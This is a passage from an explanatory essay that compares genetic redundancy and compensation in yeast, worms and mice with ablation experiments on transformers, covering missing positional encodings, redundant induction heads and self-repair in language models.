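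About 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes were synthetically lethal. Roughly 4,500 nonessential genes make about 10 million possible pairs, so the rate is around one in a thousand. But about 3,300 of these genes become essential when the right second gene is missing, compared with about 1,000 yeast genes that are essential on their own. An experimenter who deletes a nonessential gene together with one or two likely partners and sees no effect has therefore learned little about whether the gene has a backup.

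Interactions also reflect how genes work together. Many proteins work only as part of a complex, a group of proteins bound together. If one deletion has broken a nonessential complex, a second deletion in the same complex may do little further harm, which gives a positive interaction. Costanzo and colleagues found mainly positive interactions within 21% of nonessential complexes and mainly negative ones within 5%. But 82% of essential complexes had mainly negative interactions among their members. The mutations in these complexes only weakened the proteins, and a cell that can tolerate one weakened protein in an essential complex often cannot tolerate a second.

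But a positive interaction doesn't always mean that two genes belong to the same complex. Some mutations delay cell division, and Costanzo and colleagues suggest that the delay can give a cell time to correct the damage from a second mutation. This would hide the second defect even though the two genes have unrelated functions.

About 1,000 of the genes showed few interactions of either kind. Costanzo and colleagues tested one genetic background under one growth condition, and they expect other backgrounds or conditions to reveal more interactions. They also suggest that some duplicated genes have so much backup that only triple mutants will reveal it. The muscle genes fit that description, since removing two of them left a third that could still start muscle formation.

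### Duplicate genes and distributed robustness

If deleting either of two genes alone has no visible effect but deleting both is harmful, this suggests that each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. This can happen in two different ways. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, reserve "redundancy" for parts that perform the same function, such as two copies of a gene that have not diverged much since duplication. In "distributed robustness", no two parts have the same function, but the system can tolerate the loss of one. For example, a cell may have two chemical pathways to the same product, and blocking one may do little harm even if the pathways have no enzyme in common.

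Their main example is the vulva of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the organ through which it lays eggs. Six cells can form it, but normally only three do, in response to a chemical signal from a neighbouring cell. Two genes, *sli-1* and *gap-1*, restrain the response at different points. SLI-1 promotes the breakdown of the receptor that detects the signal, while GAP-1 inhibits a protein further along the pathway. Worms that lack only one of these genes develop a normal pattern of cells, but in worms that lack both, too many cells form vulval tissue.

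The explanation is probably a plateau, in which exactly three cells respond over a wide range of signal strength. Losing one restraint strengthens the response, but only losing both strengthens it enough to leave the plateau. Neither gene took over the other's task or needed to become more active after the other was gone, so a researcher who looked only for raised expression of a substitute could not have explained why the single mutants were healthy.

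*Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (2003) found that deleting a yeast gene was more likely to be harmless if the gene had a duplicate, and that duplicates compensated more often when their sequences were more similar. Deleting the more active copy of a pair was also more likely to cause severe harm than deleting the less active one. From these patterns, the study estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

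Andreas Wagner, in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, argues that distributed robustness is at least as important as duplication for an organism's ability to tolerate mutations. He draws on large deletion studies and on the fact that duplicate genes often diverge in function, which makes them worse substitutes. His view is compatible with the estimate of "at least a quarter", which is a lower bound. The remaining harmless deletions are not all evidence for distributed robustness, because some are of genes that the cells did not need in that environment.

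The distinction matters when choosing what to remove next. An experimenter can find a duplicate gene by searching a database for similar sequences, but with distributed robustness there is no similar sequence to search for. Costanzo and colleagues found that among pairs of nonessential yeast genes with negative interactions, only 43% were functionally related, even in the loose sense of acting in the same compartment of the cell. Stronger interactions tended to join more closely related genes, but a bad outcome after a double deletion is not enough to establish that two genes do the same job.

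### Genetic background, timing and rescue

The effect of a mutation also depends on the organism's genetic background, meaning the versions of other genes it carries. Félix and Wagner describe preliminary results in which the same mutations in vulva-signalling pathways had different effects in different wild strains of the worm. Without the mutations, all these strains make the same normal pattern of cells, so the differences between them appear only when an experimenter disturbs the system.

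Genetic background can bias a comparison even between littermates. Mouse geneticists have often made a mutation in stem cells from one inbred strain and bred the resulting animals with a second strain. Their grandchildren carry a mixture of genes from both. Most of the mixture varies at random between mutant and normal littermates, which adds noise but no consistent bias. But chromosomes pass from parent to offspring in long blocks, so mutants usually carry the first strain's versions of the genes next to the mutation, while littermates with two normal copies of the target gene usually carry the second strain's. A difference in behaviour or anatomy may therefore come from a neighbouring gene that differs between the strains, rather than from the mutation.

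Breeders usually address this by backcrossing, which means mating carriers of the mutation with the second strain for many generations. Each generation halves the expected share of unlinked genes at which carriers still have a copy from the first strain. After ten crosses the share is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The block around the mutation shrinks much more slowly, because only a break in the chromosome close to the mutation can shorten it. Researchers can avoid the block by making the mutation directly in the second strain.

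Neither remedy would have solved the problem with *Myf5*, because the mutation itself disturbed *Mrf4*. The disturbance would have persisted after any number of crosses and in any strain.

Conditional knockouts address compensation during development. The experimenter marks the gene with short DNA sequences that an enzyme recognises, and has the enzyme cut the gene out only in a chosen tissue or at a chosen time. The animal can then develop with the gene in place. A conditional knockout is closer to a test-time ablation than an ordinary knockout is, although cells can still adjust after the cut.

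El-Brolosy and Stainier list several mouse genes whose loss has worse effects when it happens late or in only one tissue than when it is lifelong. The clearest case is *Rb1*, a gene that restrains cell division. Resting cells can start dividing again when experimenters remove *Rb1* from them, but resting cells from mice that never had the gene cannot, at least partly because they have more of a related protein, p107. Similarly, mice that lack *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, but mice that lack it only in liver cells develop fatty livers.

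Something other than compensation could also explain such a difference. El-Brolosy and Stainier point out that an ordinary knockout also removes the gene from other tissues, which may change the conditions in which the liver cells work. Isolating the effect of timing would require removing the gene from the same tissue early in some animals and later in others.

Timing can also affect the result of removing two genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that mice with mutations in both *Sprn* and *Prnp* are viable, but that knocking down *Sprn* in mice that already lack *Prnp* kills the embryos. If the knockdown was specific, the double mutants must have compensated for the loss of both genes. A healthy double knockout, like a healthy single one, could then mean either that the mice don't need the missing genes or that they compensated for the loss.

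A third remedy is genetic rescue, in which researchers put a working copy of the gene back into the mutant, often at another place in the genome. If the defect came from a neighbouring gene, restoring the target should not cure it. This would have been a good test for the deadliest *Mrf4* knockout, because restoring *Mrf4* alone would have left the mice without *Myf5*, and their rib defects would probably have remained.

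Rescue would have been a less informative test for the 1993 double mutants. Since Myf5 can start muscle formation, putting it back would probably have restored muscle whether or not *Mrf4* was working. The experimenters could then have taken the rescue as confirmation that only *MyoD* and *Myf5* mattered. A successful rescue shows that restoring the gene is enough to prevent the defect, but other missing genes may have contributed to the defect.

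Rescue may also leave expression of related genes raised, as in the zebrafish mutants that received normal messenger RNA. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mouse cells that lacked β-actin, a protein of the cell's internal skeleton. Expression of γ-actin rose in these cells and stayed high after experimenters restored β-actin.

### Does a knockout reveal a gene's function?

Geneticists have disagreed about how much knockout defects reveal about a gene's normal function. Rudnicki, commenting on the early muscle work in The Scientist's *Hot Papers*, credited gene targeting with dissecting the roles of the muscle genes. The knockouts did distinguish genes that had similar effects when forced on in cultured cells. *MyoD* and *Myf5* matter for making myoblasts, the cells that later become muscle fibres, while mice without *myogenin* had myoblasts but formed very few fibres.

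Valdez, Richardson and colleagues, in *Failure of Myf5 to support myogenic differentiation without myogenin, MyoD, and MRF4*, were more cautious, though they were not replying to Rudnicki's comment, and argued that the defects in mutant mice do not necessarily reflect essential functions of the missing proteins. Their evidence was that myoblasts from newborn mice without *myogenin*, or without both *MyoD* and *Mrf4*, mature normally in a dish but not in the body. The cells lack the same genes in both places, so the failure must depend partly on their surroundings. When Valdez and colleagues removed all three genes, *Myf5* alone could not support muscle maturation.

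Their caution is justified, because a knockout shows what a particular organism can do without a gene under particular conditions. To determine what the gene does in a normal animal, researchers need further evidence, such as when the gene is active, what its protein acts on, and what happens when the conditions change.

In *MyoD is required for myogenic stem cell function in adult skeletal muscle* (1996), Megeney, Kablar and colleagues, including Rudnicki, found a defect in the apparently normal *MyoD* mutants. They crossed these mutants with mice that lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres from damage. Mice lacking both proteins had much more severe muscle disease and died early. Without dystrophin, muscle fibres keep breaking down, and the animal depends on its ability to replace them. MyoD and dystrophin do entirely different jobs, so their genes are not redundant in the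 way that *MyoD* and *Myf5* are. Megeney and colleagues then injured the muscle of mice that lacked only *MyoD*, and it regenerated poorly. The 1992 examination of uninjured muscle could not have detected this defect.

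## Language models trained without positional encodings

Most transformers receive explicit information about the order of their input through positional encodings, because attention on its own ignores word order. Language models trained from the start without these encodings still predict text almost as well as ordinary ones, probably because another part of the architecture, the causal mask, indirectly provides information about position. Models with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask perform very poorly.

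### How a transformer can tell the order of words

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can read from, and a better match gives a token's value more weight. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output for token $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}.$$

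Attention computes a weighted sum over the words, which does not depend on their order. If every word can attend to every other, "bit" therefore gets the same output in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". The other parts of a layer process each token separately, so they cannot restore the order.

Positional encodings supply the missing information in several ways:

- With learned encodings, training finds a list of numbers for each position, and the network adds it to whatever token stands there.
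- Sinusoidal encodings work the same way, but the numbers are fixed in advance by sine and cosine waves.
- ALiBi lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with the distance between the two tokens.
- Rotary encodings, the usual choice in recent language models, rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

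A model that predicts the next token also has a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, so the sum in the formula runs only over $j \le t$. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a passage at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the input. The mask also treats early and late tokens differently, since the first token can attend only to itself and the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens.

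*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) uses a small example to show how a causal transformer can detect token order without positional encodings. Take the sequences *a b c* and *b a c*. In the first layer, *c* attends to the same three tokens in both sequences, so its output is the same. The outputs at *a* and *b* differ, because in *a b c* only *b* attends to both *a* and *b*, while in *b a c* only *a* does. In the second layer, *c* attends to those outputs, so its own output can depend on the order. A causal transformer can therefore distinguish the two sequences at *c* only if it has at least two layers.

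### Nearly the same perplexity

A network may be able to represent word order without training finding a way to use it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) by training models from scratch with and without encodings. They trained their larger models, which had 1.3 billion weights, on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They also trained a model with 247 million weights on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

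They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Encoding | Perplexity on the Pile | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 20.97 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 20.42 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 20.16 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 19.71 |

On WikiText-103, the model without positional encodings had a perplexity 0.55 higher than the model with learned ones, which is within run-to-run variation. Haviv and colleagues mention earlier work in which five seeds of a similar model differed by up to 0.9, so confirming a gap this small would take several runs of each model. Still, the model without encodings came last at every model size and sequence length they tried, which suggests that it has a small but real disadvantage.

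Even on one dataset, the effect of removing the positional encoding depends on the baseline encoding, the model's size and the sequence length. On the Pile, the gap between models without positional encodings and models with ALiBi is 0.59, about twelve times the gap against learned encodings. The ALiBi gap fell from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, but in the largest models it rose from 0.33 to 0.81 as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

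The result was also older than many people thought. In 2019, Irie and colleagues had trained models with 12, 24 and 42 layers without positional encodings. On text from books, these models did better than models with sinusoidal encodings.

Haviv and colleagues used probes to test whether their models had recovered position. A probe is a small network trained to predict some property from the activations of a larger network, whose weights stay fixed. These probes predicted a token's position in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. In the model without encodings, the probe was no better than chance at the input. It was much better after four layers, and by the middle layers it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned encodings. It was most accurate near the start of a sequence.

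A successful probe shows that position information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, Haviv and colleagues chose one token in each of 100 WikiText-103 passages and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss on the chosen tokens rose from about 4 to about 11. They concluded that the model uses the positions it recovers, since otherwise the loss should have stayed similar.

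This test is weaker than it looks because the shuffle also moved the token just before the target. A transformer makes its prediction from that token's position, so it can always distinguish that token from the others. The shuffle would therefore have worsened predictions even for a model that didn't use the order of the earlier tokens. A better test would have left the last token in place and shuffled only the rest.

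Arithmetic gives firmer evidence that models can use token order without positional encodings. In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) trained small six-layer models to add three-digit numbers. A model that ignored order could not do this task, because sums such as 123+456 and 321+546 contain the same symbols but have different answers. Accuracy averaged 100.00% over five runs with learned positional encodings and 99.59% over five runs without any.

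### Removing the causal mask as well

If the causal mask makes positional encodings dispensable, a model that lacks both should fail. Haviv and colleagues tested this with masked language models, the family that includes BERT. These models learn to fill in blanks in a passage using the text on both sides, so they have no causal mask. Their perplexity was 4.06 with learned encodings and 147.18 without encodings.

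It is possible to prove that such a model must ignore word order. Let $X$ be the list of input tokens, $P$ a reordering of it and $f$ the network. With neither encodings nor a mask,

$$f(PX) = P f(X).$$

In a masked language model without positional encodings, reordering the input only reorders the outputs in the same way. This is true of every layer whatever the weights, so training cannot change it. Every blank starts as the same mask token, with the same query, and attends to the same set of tokens. All the blanks in a passage therefore get the same prediction, even if one stands for a verb and another for a name. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) call such models "bag-of-words models" in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*.

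This and the earlier result together approximate a double ablation. The table gives the average loss in nats (natural-log units).

| | With learned encodings | Without encodings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask (next-token prediction) | 2.569 | 2.573 | 0.004 |
| No causal mask (filling in blanks) | 1.401 | 4.992 | 3.590 |

The pattern resembles synthetic lethality in yeast, where cells survive either of two gene deletions but not both. But the rows differ in training objective, architecture and sequence length (1,024 tokens in the top row, 128 in the bottom) as well as in the mask, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. Removing the mask from a next-token model wouldn't solve this, because each position could then attend to the token it has to predict.

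The symmetry argument partly compensates for this limitation, and to a large extent. Zuo and Guerzhoy point out that it also applies to next-token prediction, because without positional encodings or a causal mask, reordering the earlier tokens doesn't change the prediction from the last token. The argument doesn't determine how high the perplexity would be. A model that predicts only one next token wouldn't have to give the same answer for several blanks, so it might fail less badly than the masked model did.

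Zuo and Guerzhoy also ran a double ablation, this time keeping the task the same. They removed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, from one layer at a time. With these connections removed from the fourth layer, accuracy on addition was 99.75% with positional encodings and 69.13% without them. If the two removals had acted independently, accuracy with both would have been about 99.3%, the product of their separate effects. In the notation used for yeast, $\varepsilon$ is about −0.30.

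Removing residual connections had the largest effect in the fourth layer. In the other five, it lowered the performance of the models without encodings by between 0.1 and 9.8 points. Zuo and Guerzhoy caution that residual connections might help preserve position or might just make training easier, and that the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Compensation or redundancy?

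Haviv and colleagues describe their models as "effectively compensating for the missing information". As geneticists use the term, compensation would mean that the loss of the encodings caused a change elsewhere that restored the function. The alternative is redundancy, in which the substitute was already present.

Causal transformers without positional encodings carry at least some positional information before any training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) froze transformers with random weights, fed them random vectors instead of words, and trained only a probe on top. The probe could estimate each token's position, and it did better when the transformer had more layers.

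Their explanation is statistical. With random weights, a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output at position $m$ is roughly an average of $m$ random vectors. Averages of more items vary less. If $d$ is the length of each token's list of numbers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, the variance of the attention output is about

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.$$

The variance therefore shows how far along the sequence a token is. It halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501, which fits the finding that probes are less accurate later in a sequence. In a model like BERT, every token averages over the whole passage, so the variance does not depend on position.

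An ordinary language model has the same causal mask, so the raw positional signal from the mask is redundant with the model's encodings from the start. Because the mask's main function is to hide later tokens, this overlap is closer to what Félix and Wagner call distributed robustness than to a duplicate gene.

The positional signal from the mask helps only if the network learns to use it, and a head that spreads its attention evenly does not yet do so. Models without encodings may learn to use the mask more than ordinary models do, which would be compensation. One of Haviv's probe results is weak evidence for this. The model without encodings seemed to carry more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model, although both had a mask. However, ALiBi steers attention towards recent tokens, which may itself blur the signal from the mask.

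### Rival accounts of how position is recovered

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the models in effect count how many tokens each token can attend to. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that this is possible. The first layer can recover absolute position. For example, if a head attends equally to $t$ tokens and one of them is the marker that opens the sequence, the marker receives $1/t$ of the attention, which determines $t$. Later layers can then convert absolute position into the distance between two tokens.

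The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models. Models without positional encodings had patterns most like those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned amount to each attention score based on the distance between tokens. Their patterns were least like those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This does not contradict the probe results, since a network can represent absolute positions and still attend by distance.

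Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different positional signal. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their outputs should be similar, and the similarity should fade with distance. They measured how often the nearer of two tokens was also the more similar one, where chance is about 0.5. In both untrained and trained models, this fraction was usually above 0.8 after the first layer.

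Zuo and colleagues also tested the variance account and found that in trained models, variance often stopped tracking position in the later layers. On the addition task, the score for variance fell to 0.51 in the last layer, compared with 0.85 for similarity. Chi and colleagues had likewise found that the pattern they predicted survived training only in the lowest layer. Zuo and colleagues think that neither variance nor similarity fully explains how models solve tasks that depend on order.

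Zuo and colleagues and Chi's group disagree about whether untrained networks contain absolute position information, though both found some kind of positional signal before training. Zuo and colleagues concluded that there is no absolute position information because a probe did poorly on the raw outputs of an untrained model. The set-ups may explain the difference. Zuo's probe was trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on the digits 0 to 4, so it could have learned features of particular digits, whereas Chi's random vectors had no such features to learn.

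All this evidence concerns what a network contains or could compute. For example, to show that a trained model relies on variance, researchers would have to equalise the variance across positions and see whether the model's predictions get worse. This would be like knocking down the suspected substitute genes in a healthy mutant.

The type of positional signal may matter for particular skills. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that values such as $1/t$ get very close together late in a sequence, which makes it hard to distinguish the previous token from the one before it, as induction heads must. In tests on sequences longer than those in training, models without encodings did poorly on an induction task, despite an extensive search for good training settings.

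Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Across ten reasoning and arithmetic tasks, models without encodings performed best on inputs longer than those in training. The later paper attributes the conflict to the comparison models, which had not been trained on the absolute encodings for the higher positions. Whichever ranking is right, average perplexity on ordinary text would not have revealed the strength or the weakness.

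### Removing encodings after training

The models discussed so far lacked positional encodings from the start. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method that deletes the encodings from a trained model and then briefly retrains it. The aim was practical, since models with rotary encodings fail on passages much longer than those they trained on.

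They trained models with about half a billion weights for 16,000 steps and varied when the encodings disappeared:

| Rotary encodings removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The models in the top three rows end up with the same architecture and have processed the same amount of text, but those that had encodings for longer perform better. Encodings therefore helped the models learn something they kept after losing the encodings. Comparing only the first and last rows would have suggested that the finished model needs encodings to reach 21.72.

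For the last 2,000 steps of the DroPE run, Gelberg and colleagues restarted training with a peak step size more than three times the original one, which makes the recovery harder to interpret. A run that restarted in the same way but kept its encodings would show how much the restart contributed.

Gelberg and colleagues trace the benefit of positional encodings to the start of training. If a passage consists of one word repeated, then without encodings all the keys are identical, so attention is even whatever the query and key weights are. Changing those weights doesn't affect the loss, so training has no basis for adjusting them. Rotary encodings make attention uneven even in this passage. Real passages vary, but the initial embeddings of different tokens are all small and close together. Gelberg and colleagues proved that this near-uniformity persists through the layers of an untrained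 model and limits how fast attention to particular positions can develop.

Their measurements agree with the theory. At the start of training, the push towards attending to the current or previous token was much weaker without encodings, especially in deeper layers. This is compatible with Chi's finding, which assumed that all tokens differ, because the positional information is present but attention is slow to start using it. However, the theory covers only the early phase of training and does not by itself explain why a gap remains after 16 billion tokens.

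SmolLM, which has 360 million weights and was trained on far more text (600 billion tokens), also regained over 95% of its benchmark performance after less than 5 billion tokens of retraining without positional encodings. After the longest retraining, its average benchmark score slightly exceeded the original.

A language model can reach good perplexity without positional encodings, but a model trained with them may still depend on them. Measuring that dependence requires the loss immediately after the encodings are removed, before any retraining. Gelberg and colleagues plot this loss but don't give a number. The loss would also need careful interpretation, because removing the encodings both takes away information and gives later computations unfamiliar input.

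*How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, a study of image models, includes a control for this.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that giving attention heads the rotations for shuffled positions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the rotations altogether. Shuffled rotations are familiar to the network but wrong, so the harm probably came from missing position information rather than unfamiliar input. The size of the drop also depended on the rest of the network. In the smallest model, removing one head's rotations in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. When the experimenters had already intervened in the first half, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

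In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) applied DroPE to a language model with 9 billion weights, which later grew to 120 billion. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats, equivalent to a 13% rise in perplexity, and then recovered quickly. That rise is about thirty times the 0.004-nat difference between Haviv's models with and without learned encodings, but the models and encodings are too different for the ratio to mean much. A standard transformer's loss might rise more, because 15 of this model's 20 layers process tokens one after another and update a running memory, so they register word order without any positional encoding.

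## Attention heads switched off before and after training

In most of the positional-encoding experiments, the models trained without encodings had little else in common with the models whose encodings were removed after training. Singh and colleagues used one small transformer and switched off the same attention heads before and after training, so their results are easier to compare.

The transformer is attention-only, with two layers of eight heads each. Its input is a picture of a handwritten character, a label, a second character, a second label, and then one of the two characters again. The task is to give the label that came with that character. There are 50 characters and five labels. Singh and colleagues pair them at random in every sequence, so the model has to use the context instead of memorising pairs.

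Early in training, the model learns to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy stays there for a while, then rises abruptly to 99.99%. The finished model also handles characters and label combinations that were missing from its training data.

### How an induction circuit works

The abrupt rise coincides with the formation of induction heads. Together with the first-layer heads they depend on, these form an induction circuit. Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five steps. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where letters stand for characters and digits for labels, the correct answer is 0:

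1. At each token, a first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The head copies information about that token into the current token's list of numbers. The list for label 0 now includes information about A.
3. A second-layer head takes its query from the final A, its keys from the information copied in step 2, and its values mainly from the labels themselves.
4. The query matches the key at label 0, so the head attends to label 0.
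5. The head copies label 0 to the output.

A previous-token head performs the first two steps, and the induction head performs the other three. Singh and colleagues measured how strongly a head behaves like an induction head by subtracting its attention to the wrong label from its attention to the right one. All eight second-layer heads scored above zero. Head 3 scored highest and formed first.

### Removing one head, keeping one head, training one head

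Singh and colleagues then ran three kinds of ablation on the second layer:

| Experiment | Active second-layer heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the finished model | Seven | Almost unchanged, except without Head 3 (about 98–99%) |
| Keep one head in the finished model | One | About 98% for Head 3, and generally lower for weaker induction heads |
| Train from scratch with one head | One | Near-perfect for every head, but reached later |

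The second experiment shows that Head 3 can do almost the whole task by itself, and so can the other seven heads together. In the first experiment alone, those seven heads look useless and even Head 3 looks nearly so. Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads' contributions add up, and they warn that removing parts one at a time can hide what each part does.

Accuracy can stay flat even when the heads' contributions add up, because once the correct label is well ahead of the other, further contributions in its favour don't change the answer. The worm vulva described by Félix and Wagner has a similar plateau. The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. Losing Head 3 lowers accuracy by only one or two percentage points, but it raises the error rate from 0.01% to at least 1%, an increase of at least a hundredfold.

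The yeast geneticists' formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly Head 3 and the other seven heads compensate for each other's absence. Accuracy is about 98% with either Head 3 or the other seven switched off, so if the two effects were independent, it would be about 96% with all eight off. Switching off all eight removes the whole second layer, and a single layer cannot form an induction head, so accuracy should be close to the 50% expected by chance with two labels. Subtracting the 96% from this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about −0.46.

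Removing Head 3 cannot change what the other seven heads in its layer compute, because they all process the same input in parallel. The other seven were therefore already doing the job before Head 3 was removed, which is redundancy rather than compensation.

Neither test on the finished model can show whether learning required several heads. The third experiment shows that it did not, and that the extra heads only made learning faster. It also shows that heads that did poorly alone in the finished model can learn to be nearly perfect when trained alone. However, it does not show which heads an ordinary model uses, and its final accuracies give no sign that Head 3 was special.

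Head 3 learned fastest when trained on its own, which may be why it became the strongest head in the full model. Head 1 was the second to form in the full model but the third slowest on its own, so Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3's presence sped it up. All the single-head runs started from the same initial weights, so the order and length of the delays could differ with another seed.

### Holding activations fixed during training

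Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out why the circuit forms so abruptly. They illustrate the idea with a toy model that learns three quantities and multiplies them. In the simplest version, each quantity is one number and the target product is 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

The second expression is the rate at which training changes $a$. If all three numbers start near zero, each barely changes at first because the product of the other two is tiny. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the loss drops suddenly. If an experimenter clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate becomes $1 - a$, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A smooth curve after clamping therefore suggests that the part still being learned has no interacting pieces.

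Their first attempt at clamping was to copy the first layer's weights from a finished network and keep them fixed. The second layer then learned much faster if the copied weights came from a network with the same seed. Different networks apparently store the copied information in different directions, and the second layer has to learn where to look. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations instead, with Head 3 as the only second-layer head:

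| Clamped throughout training | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All first-layer work (steps 1 and 2) | Abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3) | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer work and copying | Almost smoothly |
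| Everything except copying | Smoothly |

They conclude that three parts delay each other: the first layer's computation, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label, which researchers had often assumed was easy. Some of the clamps also make the task easier by separating information that an ordinary second layer has to untangle, so the durations don't measure exactly how difficult each part is.

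Adding more characters or more labels made the full circuit form later. With the other parts clamped, more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse.

The timing of the intervention also mattered. When Singh and colleagues trained normally and supplied a perfect attention pattern only while testing saved checkpoints, copying still seemed to appear abruptly, because the unfinished parts of the network had held back its development during training. To see how copying develops when the other parts already work, the experimenters had to keep those parts in place throughout training.

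### Self-repair in finished language models

In a deeper model, later layers can respond when an earlier part is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers are free to respond.

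For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. When an attention layer was switched off, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

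Researchers had already found "backup" heads, which take over when other heads are switched off, in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Testing whether dropout strengthens self-repair would require two models that differ only in dropout.

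In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect lost.

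Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to normalisation. Before producing its output, the model divides each token's list of numbers by the list's overall magnitude. Removing a head usually reduces that magnitude, so the division enlarges every remaining contribution. By their rough estimate, this accounts for up to 30% of the repair. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3.

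Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. They also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired. That is compatible with the overlap between Singh's heads, since the overlap didn't depend on any later part of the model responding.

### Fixed counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. On this account, the parts that seem to compensate are counterweights that constantly oppose the removed signal. Deleting the signal releases this opposition without switching on anything new.

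A plain deletion cannot distinguish a switch from a counterweight, because it tests only one level of the signal. The experiments therefore used graded ablation. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The experimenters set the signal in these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. The proposed law is a straight line:

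$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The response of a backup that switches on after damage would stay level down to some dose and then jump, while a counterweight's response has a constant negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the response at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

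This could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Replacing a neuron's output with zero or an average changes it by a different amount on each prompt, so the apparent repair varies even if the underlying response is fixed.

The evidence is good for this task but narrow. The experimenters chose components whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, and other tasks may work differently. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve might have predicted them just as well. The best evidence from elsewhere comes from GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

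### Finding backup heads by joint removal

Attention heads in GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three of them, called "name mover" heads, promote "Mary". Removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight documented backup heads then contribute more.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find such backups. They begin with a set of heads $S$ that is already known to matter. For every other head $u$, they measure how much removing $u$ changes the output, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ already gone. The score is the difference:

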